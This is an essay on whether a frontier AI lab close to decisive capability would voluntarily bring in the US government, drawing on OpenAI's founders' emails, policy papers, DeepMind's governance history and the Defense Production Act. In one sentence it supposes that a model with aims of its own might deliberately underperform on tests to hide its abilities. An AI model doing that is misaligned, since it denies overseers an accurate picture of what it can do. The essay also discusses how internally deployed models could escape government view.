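# Whether an AI lab close to decisive capability would bring in the government voluntarily

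## What it would mean for a lab to bring in the government

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best-known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A lab usually runs its strongest model internally for weeks or months before anyone outside sees it. During that time the staff can find out what the model does, but government officials mostly cannot unless someone at the lab tells them.

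The delay matters little for most models. It would matter a great deal for a model that was a decisive capability, meaning AI that could give whoever controls it a lasting military, economic or political advantage that rivals could not undo. The lab's leaders would then have to choose whether to tell the government, let it in, hand over the work or carry on alone. Most of the evidence about what they would do comes from the United States, so "the government" here usually means the American one.

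### What outsiders can see

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI safety group Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. Companies publish little about the practice, so examples are scattered. OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. It finished Voice Engine, a speech model, in late 2022 and opened it to the public in early 2024. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out.

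Much of this delay is ordinary engineering. Staff have to train the model to refuse harmful requests, bring down the cost of running it and build the systems that serve it to customers. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by veterans of the first Trump administration, estimates in its 2026 paper *Under the Radar* that the labs' undisclosed models were about two months ahead of the best public ones in early 2026. This doesn't show that the gap has narrowed since GPT-4, because GPT-4's six months was the calendar delay of a single model, while the two months is a lead in capability. A two-month lead is also a larger gap in capability when progress is faster.

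Labs may also keep some models internal permanently. In recursive self-improvement, AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does more of that research. A model good enough to take part in that loop may be worth more to its owner as a researcher than as a product. Stix and colleagues imagine a lab going from hundreds of human researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions, which would make the income from selling access look small. In *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a commentary for the magazine AI Frontiers, Acharya and Delaney pointed out that selling access would also give competitors the same tool. They described policymakers as "flying blind" about what the labs had already built.

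The loop would also remove one of the few signs of progress that outsiders can see. Large gains in capability have so far needed more chips and electricity, which outsiders can track, but gains from better software need neither. Stix and colleagues conclude that a very fast run of progress inside one company might produce no visible warning at all. They present this as a scenario, but the government already depends, to a lesser degree, on companies to reveal what they can do. According to the America First Policy Institute, the US government has no view into Safe Superintelligence, the company of OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, because that company has never released a model.

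### Would the lab itself know?

The people inside a lab may not be able to tell when they are about to reach decisive capability, though so far it has been assumed that they can.

Developers often learn what a model can do by using it. Stix and colleagues expect this to be especially true of internal models, which may go into daily use without the testing that precedes a public release. A test that fails to find a dangerous ability does not show that the ability is missing, and a model with aims of its own might underperform on purpose. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, adds that new abilities have surprised developers before, and that future gains may come in jumps. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people across all cognitive work.)

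A lab's AI could also speed up the lab's progress. Stix and colleagues give a rough calculation based on algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little computing power a given level of performance requires. They assume that it improves threefold a year. If a lab's AI raised this to ninefold a year, a year's worth of progress at the old rate would take six months, since $9^{1/2} = 3$.

They describe this as tripling the rate of progress, which is a little loose. Multiplying the yearly factor by three, from 3 to 9, only doubles the speed of research, since $9 = 3^2$. An AI that tripled the speed would bring 27-fold gains a year and do what used to be a year's work in four months. The conclusion still holds after this correction and becomes somewhat stronger. Each new system speeds up work on the next, leaving the lab's leaders less and less time to notice, argue and contact the government.

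Another difficulty is that a capability is decisive only relative to what competitors have, at home or in China. A lab can test its own model, but it cannot test theirs if they are hidden. It could have a decisive lead without knowing it, or believe it had one when a rival had already caught up. A lab that promised to call the government "when the time comes" would therefore have no obvious trigger, and would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether that time had come.

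### Notice, access, a say, control

"Bringing in the government" covers at least four arrangements, which differ in how much the lab gives up.

Notice means that officials learn about the model. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to tell the government when they planned to train a model above a set amount of computing power, and to share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Hastings-Woodhouse observes that the order never required companies to run any particular test, so officials had to rely on each lab's own account of its model.

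With access, officials can test or use the model themselves. The current example is the early-access order, the executive order of 2 June 2026 in which Trump asked labs to show certain models to the government before release. Labs may give agencies up to 30 days with a model before other trusted partners get it, and the agencies decide which models qualify by means of a classified set of tests, at present for hacking ability. The America First Policy Institute points to a hole in this. The early access applies to models that a lab plans to release, so a model that never leaves the building could escape it. (The order also provides for talks about models "under development", but it is unclear whether those talks would get officials any access.)

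Giving the government a say means giving it a share in the decisions. In June 2026 OpenAI showed the government its GPT-5.6 models and its release plans. At the government's request, it then limited the first release to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to officials, according to the company's statement in ComplianceHub's *When Frontier Models Go Private*. OpenAI said publicly that it was unhappy with this. It still decided what to build, but officials had influenced who could use the models and when.

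Control means that the government directs the lab's work. No frontier lab has been under such control, and the closest model is nuclear weapons production. Private American companies help make the components but may never possess an assembled weapon, as Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, notes in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. Hastings-Woodhouse sketches a possible equivalent for AI, a single project under direct government control whose staff would need a board's approval before training a new model. She takes no position on whether this is likely or desirable.

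A lab can brief the government and still refuse to give it control. A briefing takes an afternoon and gives up some secrecy, whereas government control could deprive the founders of their authority and the investors of much of what they paid for. So a lab's readiness to tell officials about a new model is only weak evidence about whether it would let them run the company. But officials who know about a model can ask for more involvement, and a lab that foresees this has a reason not to tell them.

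### What counts as voluntary

A step is voluntary if the lab takes it without legal compulsion or an explicit threat. Companies often act to head off something worse, and such steps are only partly voluntary.

As written, the early-access order only invites labs to cooperate. But on 12 June, ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from providing its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign person, including its own foreign staff, and Anthropic withdrew both models from all users. OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 later that month. Tom's Hardware reported, citing an unnamed source, that the government had warned the company not to go ahead without approval. OpenAI was complying with a request, but it had also just seen what could happen to a lab that displeased the department.

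The broadest relevant legal power is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president require companies to accept and prioritise contracts for national defence. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes powers of very different strength under the act. The mildest lets the government gather information, and Biden relied on it for his reporting rules. Another gives government orders priority for products a company already sells, which is routine in defence purchasing. The strongest let the president make a company accept a contract, and allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions seem necessary for national defence. The government used the allocation power to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War and has hardly used it since.

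It is unsettled how far those last powers would reach into an AI lab. Rozenshtein thinks the government would have a fair case for demanding an existing model on new terms. He thinks it would have a weaker case for making a lab retrain its model, since a retrained model looks like a new product and the regulations by default let companies refuse orders for things they do not supply. Hastings-Woodhouse raises the more drastic possibility that the president might allocate so much computing power to a government project that private labs would have too little left to train frontier models. The state would then have a near-monopoly without buying any shares. She adds that lawyers dispute whether this would work in practice, especially without support from Congress or the courts.

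A threat to use the Defense Production Act can change a company's behaviour whether or not its use would survive in court. The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic in February 2026 therefore mattered, even though the administration apparently dropped it within days, as Lawfare reported. Most of the Act's powers, however, were due to lapse on 30 September 2026 unless Congress extended them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*. The administration was still steering money under the Act to energy projects in late October, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026), but those awards do not show whether the power to compel contracts survived the deadline.

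### One project, or many small steps

Aschenbrenner made the best-known forecast of how the state would get involved. In June 2024 he predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The leading labs would "voluntarily" merge into it (the quotation marks are his), Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He did not think this required literal nationalization. Labs, cloud companies and the government might form a joint venture, and the labs might have a relationship with the Pentagon like Boeing's or Lockheed Martin's.

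His first reason is that a start-up cannot protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from the intelligence services of a major power, so China would steal them. He also thinks it intolerable for a chief executive to command what would be the most powerful weapon in the world, whereas American institutions have kept the armed forces in check for two centuries. And he doubts that competing companies would slow down for safety when it mattered, because each would fear being overtaken.

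The argument about command gives the state a reason to want control, but it gives a chief executive no reason to offer it. Security does give a lab a reason to ask for help, because the lab needs something that only the state can supply. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND study which found that stopping theft by a well-resourced state may be impossible without government help. Fear of theft would therefore be among the more believable motives for a lab to come forward voluntarily.

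Aschenbrenner also expected the government to act late. He recalls that Einstein's 1939 letter warning President Roosevelt about the atomic bomb led to a committee, some months of waiting and $6,000 for Enrico Fermi's research. The scientists had warned the government voluntarily, but little came of it until the full-scale effort began in December 1941.

*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a scorecard with evidence up to 21 May 2026, rates Aschenbrenner's forecasts as good on computing and energy but poor on politics. The labs had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions, and the administration had loosened export controls on chips where he expected it to tighten them. Defence contracting had grown, including a $200 million Pentagon contract for Anthropic. As of December 2026, the labs are still separate companies. His forecast is behind schedule but has not failed, since its deadline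 is still a year or two away.

The main alternative is soft nationalization, in which the state gradually gains control over private labs through contracts, rules and oversight, without a change of ownership. Its proponents think a merged project is unlikely because the AI industry is very different from nuclear physics in 1940. It has absorbed more than a trillion dollars of private money and employs tens of thousands of people, and some of its labs are deeply integrated into companies that the government could hardly buy or seize. The government also wouldn't need to, because it could place officials inside the labs, vet their customers, license large training runs or demand board seats, adding one measure at a time as its worries grew.

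Events since the scorecard's cut-off fit this account better. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, treats the early-access order and the export controls on Anthropic as the clearest signs yet that Washington regards frontier AI as a security matter. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on Fable 5 after 18 days, once Anthropic had made progress on safeguards, which looks more like bargaining than a takeover. But Aschenbrenner predicted that the mood in Washington would darken around 2026 or 2027, and an early stage of his project might look much the same from outside. A merger, a single chain of command or a very large appropriation from Congress would point to his project rather than bargaining.

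The disagreement depends on how much time officials would have. Adding measures one by one works if they have months to see what each one does. Aschenbrenner thinks the critical period would be more like fighting a war, with the situation changing every week, too fast for ordinary regulation to keep up. If he is right, a lab's leaders would face one very large decision under pressure. If measures are added gradually, they may never face such a decision, because the lab would already have agreed to most of what the government wanted by the time a model gave anyone a decisive advantage.

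## OpenAI's plans for the state since 2015

Much depends on what a lab's leaders already wanted from the government, whether the state gets involved gradually or the leaders face one large decision. OpenAI has left an unusually full record of what its leaders wanted. It has published its policy positions since 2018, and a lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of its founders, revealed private emails in which the founders argued about who should control AGI.

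### A private Manhattan Project

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, emailed Musk that he thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. He wrote that if AI was coming anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first, and he asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI". A nonprofit would hold the technology on the world's behalf, and the researchers would get start-up-like pay if the project succeeded. He added that they would obviously comply with all regulation and "aggressively support" it.

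The original Manhattan Project belonged to the US Army, but in Altman's version the lab would own and direct the work while following rules written by the government. A month later he suggested a five-member governing board made up of himself, Musk, Bill Gates and the technology billionaires Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. They would decide how to use the technology "for the good of the world" whenever that was not obvious. He and Musk were also considering a public letter on regulation, which Altman advised holding back until the new lab was under way.

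By November 2015 Altman planned for the bylaws to require the board's consent before the lab released any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. He described the plan in an email that OpenAI (2024) later published in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. The email did not mention telling the government about such a technology, so officials would presumably have heard of it only if the board chose to inform them.

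The founders also expected to reveal less as they made progress. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, the co-founder who led the research, wrote to Musk that it would make sense to become "less open" as they got closer to building AI, and Musk replied "Yup". OpenAI published the exchange in *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (2024), its response to Musk's lawsuit. They were discussing whether to publish their science, not whether to brief officials.

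### The fear of an "AGI dictatorship"

The founders' clearest reference to government control dates from July 2017. Musk sent Sutskever and another co-founder, Greg Brockman, a news article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and commented that the Chinese would do whatever it took to obtain what OpenAI developed. Brockman agreed and outlined the path he and Sutskever thought OpenAI must take. It would stay a research non-profit until the end of 2017, then in 2018 become a for-profit company that also made hardware. The last stage on his list was "Government project (when: ??)".

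Two of the founders thought privately that their work should end up as a government project. The worry under discussion was theft by a foreign power. Seven years later, this was also Aschenbrenner's first reason for expecting such a project. But the email has very little detail. A passage after the list is blacked out, and the legible part doesn't cover who would decide when to hand over the work, or whether the government would run the project or mainly pay for it. The for-profit stage had a date, and the founders spent the following weeks negotiating over that stage.

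Musk wanted most of the shares, initial control of the board and the post of chief executive. His proposed board would have 12 members, or more likely 16 if it ended up "deciding the fate of the world". On 20 September Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman. He warned that these terms gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Sutskever and Brockman shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship", and told Musk that it would be a bad idea to create a company in which he could become a dictator himself. They also had doubts about Altman. They did not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and they asked how AGI connected to his "political goals". Musk replied within minutes that discussions were over.

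OpenAI's founders looked for a safeguard against a private dictator inside the company rather than in an elected government. Musk's plan had board seats for investors, the other founders and independent members, and in the published emails, neither side suggests a seat for a public official. Sutskever turned to the board again in 2023, after concluding that Altman should not be the one with "his finger on the button", as the journalists Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz recount in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*. The board dismissed Altman, who returned within days.

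Money also influenced the founders' positions. That September, Brockman wrote in his private journal that this was "the only chance we have to get out from Elon" and asked himself what would take him to $1 billion, as Fortune (2026) reported from the court record. OpenAI objected in *The truth Elon left out* that Musk had cherry-picked the journal and that the surrounding entries tell a very different story. But in the email of 20 September, which OpenAI itself published, Sutskever and Brockman conceded that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had driven their decisions, and that this was why they had not pressed harder on control.

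Brockman testified in May 2026 that his stake was worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). The jury sided with OpenAI later that month. The verdict settles little about anyone's motives, because the defence, as described in KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), was that Musk had known of the for-profit plans, supported them and sued too late. But Brockman had almost nothing to lose financially when he wrote "Government project" at the end of a list in 2017, and he could now lose a fortune if the government took over OpenAI's work on poor terms.

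By January 2018 the government had a smaller part in Brockman's thinking. His plan for the next three years consisted of custom chips, a very large data centre and the best software team. He mentioned the government only as an audience for trusted and unbiased policy advice, under the heading of keeping the "moral high ground". In the same list, he wrote that OpenAI should convey that it was "better red than dead", a Cold War slogan for preferring communist rule to nuclear war. He meant that the lab would not risk destroying the world to win a close race.

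### The pitch to intelligence officials

In April 2026 Farrow and Marantz published an investigation of Altman in *The New Yorker*, based on interviews with more than a hundred people. It describes approaches to the US government that the founders' emails do not cover. According to Landymore's summary in *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched “Insane” Plan*, Altman repeatedly told US intelligence officials from 2017 onwards that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of government money to keep pace. When the officials pressed him for a source, he said he had "heard things". One official who looked into the claim concluded that Altman had made it up, and said it "was just being used as a sales pitch".

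China did have a national plan, which the article Musk forwarded in July 2017 described as an effort to match American AI research facilities by 2020 and lead the world by 2030. The planned uses included farming, manufacturing, security and surveillance. This was a broad industrial policy, which is very different from a crash programme to build AGI.

OpenAI had an obvious reason to exaggerate, since it might need a sum that few private investors would then have put into AGI but that the US government routinely spends. Sutskever estimated that July that AGI would need up to $10 billion of hardware. That is about seventy times what the non-profit raised in its whole existence, which was less than $45 million from Musk and somewhat over $90 million from other donors.

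Altman went to the government voluntarily in 2017, years before any official compelled him to. He reported China's supposed progress in AI and wanted funding. The published accounts don't describe any offer to let officials test OpenAI's systems or share in its decisions. A lab seeking money has good reason to give notice early, and even to overstate what it has to report. If OpenAI later told the same agencies that it was close to a decisive capability, officials who remembered 2017 might suspect another sales pitch. The company would at least have a model to show them, which is much easier to check than a rumour about China.

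### The countries plan

According to the same investigation, OpenAI's leaders also considered raising money from several governments at once. In 2017 Page Hedley, who advised the company on policy and ethics, presented ways to avoid an AI arms race, including an international body for cooperation on safety. Brockman's counter-proposal was to make money for OpenAI from the rivalry between the great powers, China and Russia among them, possibly by having them bid against each other. Staff called this the "countries plan". Hedley understood Brockman's reasoning to be that this approach had worked for nuclear weapons and might also work for AI.

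Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director and now head of policy at Anthropic, described the idea as "a prisoner's dilemma, where all of the nations need to give us funding", and said it "implicitly makes not giving us funding kind of dangerous". In a prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by making the selfish choice whatever the others do, but all of them would be better off if nobody made it. Here the selfish choice would be to fund OpenAI. A country that paid while its rivals did not would gain a lead, and a country whose rivals had paid would need to pay to keep up. If every country paid, none would be ahead, and together they would have financed a technology that each had reason to fear in the others' hands, with only OpenAI sure to profit.

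In PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan*, OpenAI calls this description of the talks "ridiculous" and says nobody took such a plan seriously. It says people had at most "batted around" high-level ideas for encouraging cooperation between nations. Marantz said on the radio that the company also defended itself by saying it had talked about giving the technology to other countries, never about selling it.

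Hedley and Clark have both left OpenAI, and Clark works for its main competitor, so their account warrants some caution. But *The New Yorker* also reviewed documents from the time and reported that the plan was real and popular with executives. OpenAI also says its leaders discussed arrangements between nations for AGI. The remaining dispute is over how serious the discussion was and whether its purpose was to make money.

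The executives dropped the plan after employees talked of quitting. One junior researcher remembered thinking in a meeting that the plan was completely insane. Hedley thought the prospect of losing staff always mattered more to Altman than the argument that a plan might start a war between great powers. OpenAI had 55 employees in July 2017, so a handful of resignations would have hurt. Staff could object only because they knew about the plan. A dispute about whether to tell the government of a new model might involve a much smaller group, without the rest of the company knowing.

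On this account, OpenAI's leaders were open in 2017 to working with states in general, including authoritarian ones. A lab willing to bring in a government might therefore approach a foreign one, either instead of its own or as well.

### What OpenAI has offered on paper

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race with no time for safety precautions. It said that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

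This is a remarkable promise for a company, and OpenAI repeated it. When it set up its for-profit arm in 2019, it said it would merge with such a project even if its investors received nothing. In early 2023, it cited the clause again in *Planning for AGI and beyond* as one of the ways it had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome.

But the Charter's promise of help applies only when somebody else is ahead. It has no matching commitment for when OpenAI itself approaches AGI, which is when the government would most need to hear from the company. A government project could in principle qualify for help, though the clause does not mention governments, and OpenAI would judge whether the project's values were acceptable. OpenAI would also have to estimate a competitor's chance of success, which is hard when that competitor's best model is hidden. The Charter does not specifically commit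 OpenAI to any of the four degrees of government involvement, though it might lead to public control if the leading project were a public one.

*Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, made OpenAI's most generous offer to the state. It proposed that the leading developers coordinate, for example by joining a project set up by major governments or by agreeing to limit how fast AI capability grew each year. The joint project would amount to government control, or something close to it. The paper also said that the world would probably need an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency for AI above a certain level of capability or computing power. The agency could inspect systems, require audits, and place restrictions on how widely a lab deployed its models and how it secured them. Public authorities would therefore gain access through inspection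 and a binding say through the power to restrict.

In its 2023 proposal, OpenAI wanted companies and open-source projects below the threshold to be free of licences and audits. The heaviest duties would have fallen on OpenAI and a few others, so the proposal gives little support to some people's suspicion that leading labs favour regulation because it burdens smaller rivals. But no such agency was about to exist, so OpenAI gave up nothing by proposing it. In the meantime, OpenAI suggested that companies voluntarily begin adopting parts of the future rules.

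OpenAI also asked for more regulation in private, according to Marantz. Former national security officials from the Biden administration told him that Altman often came to the White House, urged them to regulate more heavily and complained that Biden's executive order did not go far enough.

In March 2025, OpenAI sent the Trump White House its proposals for a national AI plan. It suggested a voluntary partnership between the labs and the federal government and asked for relief from state AI laws. Officials would get notice and some access, on terms the companies could decline. The proposals no longer included the powerful inspectors OpenAI had suggested in 2023.

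In 2026 OpenAI moved partway back towards government involvement. Its April policy paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, was largely about how to spread the economic gains from AI, but it also proposed oversight of the most dangerous models that would give officials access and some say, well short of control. OpenAI (2026) issued its *public policy agenda* on 3 June, one day after Trump signed the early-access order. The agenda calls on Congress to require evaluations of the most capable models by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main AI testing body. CAISI would also monitor progress towards recursive self-improvement. OpenAI also wants the federal framework to override state laws on the same risks.

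Required evaluations would go further than the voluntary early-access order, but OpenAI's wording places the duty to evaluate on CAISI. The agenda does not specify when a lab would have to hand over a model, or whether models used only internally would count, so the requirement could have the same gap as the order. OpenAI also wants policymakers to consider bolder ideas, such as playbooks for containing a dangerous model and international bodies to coordinate on frontier risks. These bodies would resemble the 2023 proposal if they had real powers, but the agenda only suggests considering them.

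### The missing promise

On 26 April 2026, between those two policy papers, OpenAI published a new statement of its principles. In *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, Desmarais (2026) compared it with the Charter, found no mention of stepping aside for another project, and took this to mean that OpenAI would no longer do so. She may be right, but the Charter, including that clause, was still on the company's website in June, and OpenAI had not announced that it was withdrawing the promise. Even so, a rival that relied on the promise would be taking a considerable risk.

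The new text does include a role for the government, though. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote that AI labs should not make the key decisions about AI by themselves, and that democratic processes should play a part. He expected periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects to make sure it had solved serious problems "before proceeding further with our work". This would give the government a say when it mattered most. Unlike the Charter, the new text also covers the case in which OpenAI is in the lead.

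Altman's statement on collaboration is much vaguer than the Charter clause it seems to replace. The Charter gave a probability and a number of years, so someone could have argued that the condition was met. Altman does not specify what would start a period of collaboration, how long it would last or whether a government could refuse permission to go on. OpenAI would apparently decide all of this. He also reserved the right to change the principles, but promised to be open about when and why.

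### Altman on a government project

Altman had gone further in early March 2026. He said that AGI might be better as a government project, though nationalization seemed unlikely, and that elected governments should outrank companies. Of his public statements, this is the most favourable to government control. But he risked little by praising an arrangement he did not expect to happen, and he neither offered one nor proposed talks about it.

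OpenAI had signed a contract with the Pentagon on 28 February, after Anthropic refused the military unrestricted use of its models. Desmarais reports that some users boycotted ChatGPT in protest. The principle that elected governments outrank companies helped OpenAI defend the deal, though Altman may well have believed it.

A few weeks later, Altman described the danger differently. In an April blog post, he compared AGI to a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things". The only solution he saw was to share the technology widely, so that no one had the ring. A government AGI project would give the ring to the state. In *Our principles*, Altman contrasts a future in which a few companies control superintelligence with one in which power is decentralised among people, but he does not discuss one in which a government controls it. His remarks could still be consistent if he prefers broad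 distribution but regards a public monopoly as better than a private one. In that case, a government project is his second choice, and he would pursue broad distribution as long as it seemed possible.

### Deference, or a funder and ally?

OpenAI's leaders may always have been willing to defer to public authority once AGI was near. Brockman's last stage, the international agency they proposed in 2023 and Altman's remarks of March 2026 would then all reflect that willingness. Alternatively, they may have wanted money and political support from the state, and adjusted their offers to what they needed and who was in office.

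Some evidence suggests that OpenAI would defer to the government. Brockman's email was private, so he wasn't writing it to impress the public or a regulator. The 2023 proposal would have put OpenAI under inspection when it was ahead of its rivals. In June 2026, the company limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, though under some pressure.

The countries plan, a proposed bidding war that included Russia and China, is hard to reconcile with a belief that elected governments should have the last word on AGI. Even Brockman's email is ambiguous, because "government project" may have meant a project that the government paid for. The Manhattan Project was government-funded as well as government-controlled, and Altman was asking intelligence officials for billions of dollars the same year as the email.

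The changes over time also fit the second reading better. OpenAI sought public money in 2017, when it had no other way to pay for the hardware. It pressed for strict rules under a president willing to regulate, and for voluntary arrangements under one who was not. Marantz noted that the Trump administration announced huge data-centre projects almost as soon as it took office. OpenAI has also looked to foreign governments. It has raised money in the Middle East and is building a data centre in the United Arab Emirates that Marantz described as seven times the size of Central Park. Farrow reported that some national security officials fear this will give autocracies too much power over the technology.

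Altman's explanation is that he has had to adapt to changing circumstances. Farrow thought this was partly fair, but also that Altman had gone from being "the safety guy" to opposing regulation. Calling him opposed to regulation seems too strong, given that the June agenda calls for required evaluations. OpenAI has probably favoured oversight throughout, in whatever form the government of the day was likely to accept.

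A lab that sees the state as an ally has good reasons to give officials notice and access, but little reason to give them control. Its motive for involving the state could also weaken as it nears a decisive capability, because it might find private money easy to raise or expect its AI to earn whatever it needed. The state would then have less to offer OpenAI than it did in 2017, apart from protection against theft by a foreign power, the worry that prompted Brockman's list.

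## Who owns the labs and who could make the decision

A lab's leaders have to deal with the state through a company that has owners. A chief executive can normally brief officials as part of running the business, without asking shareholders. Giving up control is much harder. Alphabet (which owns Google DeepMind), OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are all Delaware corporations. Under Delaware law, the board and then the shareholders must approve a merger or a sale of nearly all of a company's assets. A contract that let the government direct the research might avoid a shareholder vote, but the board would still have to accept it.

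OpenAI and Anthropic are also public benefit corporations. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, gives the company's purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

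Directors' duty to balance shareholders' interests against the public's gives them legal protection if they accept a loss for the public's sake. Delaware courts will uphold such a decision if the directors were informed, had no personal conflict of interest and chose something a sensible person could approve. Only shareholders can sue over how directors strike this balance. In a listed company, $2 million of stock is enough to bring a case, which is about 24,000 Anthropic shares at its IPO price. Neither the public nor the government can sue, so although the duty allows directors to bring in the government at shareholders' expense, outsiders cannot use it to force them to.

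### DeepMind's bid for independence

DeepMind's founders tried to settle who would control AGI before Google bought the London lab in January 2014. As part of the sale, they obtained a ban on military uses of their technology and the promise of an ethics board. Hal Hodson reported in *DeepMind and Google* (2019), an article for The Economist's magazine *1843*, that the two sides had signed an agreement putting any AGI DeepMind created under this board's control. On paper, the ethics board would have made the decision instead of Google's directors.

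The ethics board never had any visible authority. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Elon Musk describes a single meeting of a safety council, which Musk hosted at SpaceX in 2015. Google did not reveal the board's members, and it is unclear whether the 2014 agreement still binds anyone.

DeepMind's founders also spent years negotiating with Google for a separate legal structure. In May 2021 Parmy Olson reported in *The Wall Street Journal* that they had sought, among other options, a form used by non-profit groups. They reasoned that a single corporation should not control the powerful AI they hoped to build. DeepMind's leaders had told staff about the planned separation at a 2017 retreat. Google ended the talks in 2021, and DeepMind remained a subsidiary.

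Once DeepMind's founders had sold the company, they had little to bargain with except the threat to leave. DeepMind also depended on money from its parent, Alphabet. Its 2019 accounts show that the Alphabet group waived £1.1 billion of the lab's debts. In 2023 Google merged the lab with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, which tied DeepMind's work more closely to Google's products.

The lab's leaders could tell Alphabet's management that they had built something decisive and urge it to call the government, but they could not lawfully hand over the model themselves. That decision would belong to Alphabet's board, which answers to its shareholders. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, no longer run the company, but together they have about half of the votes because their class of stock carries ten votes a share. They could therefore prevent a sale or merger, or replace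 directors who refused one.

Demis Hassabis, the co-founder who led DeepMind through those talks, has also described what he would like to happen when AGI is near. On DeepMind's podcast in 2022, he imagined slowing the push for performance and bringing together leading scientists and mathematicians to study the system. In October 2023 he told *The Guardian* that he would eventually like to see a CERN equivalent for AI safety research. By early 2025 he had a fuller plan, with a CERN-like collaboration on AGI, a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency to watch for unsafe projects, and something like a technical United Nations to decide how the world should use the systems.

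CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, belongs to its member states, each of which has one vote on its council. The United States is only an observer. Even if the United States joined a close copy of CERN for AGI, it would have much less power there than over an American government project. Hassabis's preferred recipient is therefore an international body rather than the US government, which has the most legal power over Alphabet. Google DeepMind's base in London also gives Britain some claim to hear from the lab.

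Hassabis may have become more willing to work with national governments. In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance, and he co-wrote the post announcing the new principles. The post called for companies and democratic governments to work together on AI that supports national security. He may have changed his mind about military work, or he may have accepted Google's position. Either way, Google's policy prevailed over a condition that DeepMind's founders had set when they sold the company to Google.

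### OpenAI's foundation and Microsoft's licence

OpenAI kept its non-profit in charge, at least formally. In October 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation under the OpenAI Foundation. According to Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, the foundation holds 26% of the stock and appoints the company's entire board. It can also remove directors. The foundation would need other shareholders' support to win a vote on a merger, but it could replace a board that refused to deal with the government.

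The attorneys general of Delaware and California let OpenAI's restructuring go ahead after the company accepted conditions. On questions of safety and security, its directors may consider only its mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' profits. The foundation's safety committee can stop a model's release. Of the three labs, OpenAI probably has the clearest legal permission to put public safety ahead of money, provided its directors regard bringing in the government as a safety question.

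The foundation, however, has a large financial interest of its own. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026), OpenAI has lowered its target for a private valuation to $1.25 trillion. At that valuation, the foundation's 26% stake would be worth $325 billion, which it could spend on its charitable work. The foundation's board also largely overlapped with the company's at the restructuring, and Altman sat on both, so he and most of his fellow directors would in effect be supervising themselves.

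The board's dismissal of Altman in 2023 showed another limit on its formal powers. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the board resigned and reinstated him. The directors had the legal right to dismiss him but could not keep most of the staff without him. A future board that wanted to cede control to the government against the wishes of its chief executive and staff might face the same problem, since the government would want the researchers as well as the model weights.

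Microsoft also has a legal interest in what happens if OpenAI reaches AGI. Under the partnership's earlier terms, OpenAI's board could decide that the company had reached AGI, and Microsoft had no rights to that technology. The October 2025 agreement required a panel of independent experts to verify OpenAI's declaration and gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models developed after AGI. In April 2026, the companies revised the agreement and made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive. OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft now run until 2030, up to a total cap, regardless of OpenAI's technological progress.

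The announced terms give public officials no part in declaring AGI, but a formal declaration would have been hard to keep from Washington when billions of dollars depended on it. Since April, OpenAI has had less financial reason to make one. If OpenAI decided to hand its models to a government project, the government would probably also have to negotiate with Microsoft, because OpenAI could not give away rights that Microsoft already held.

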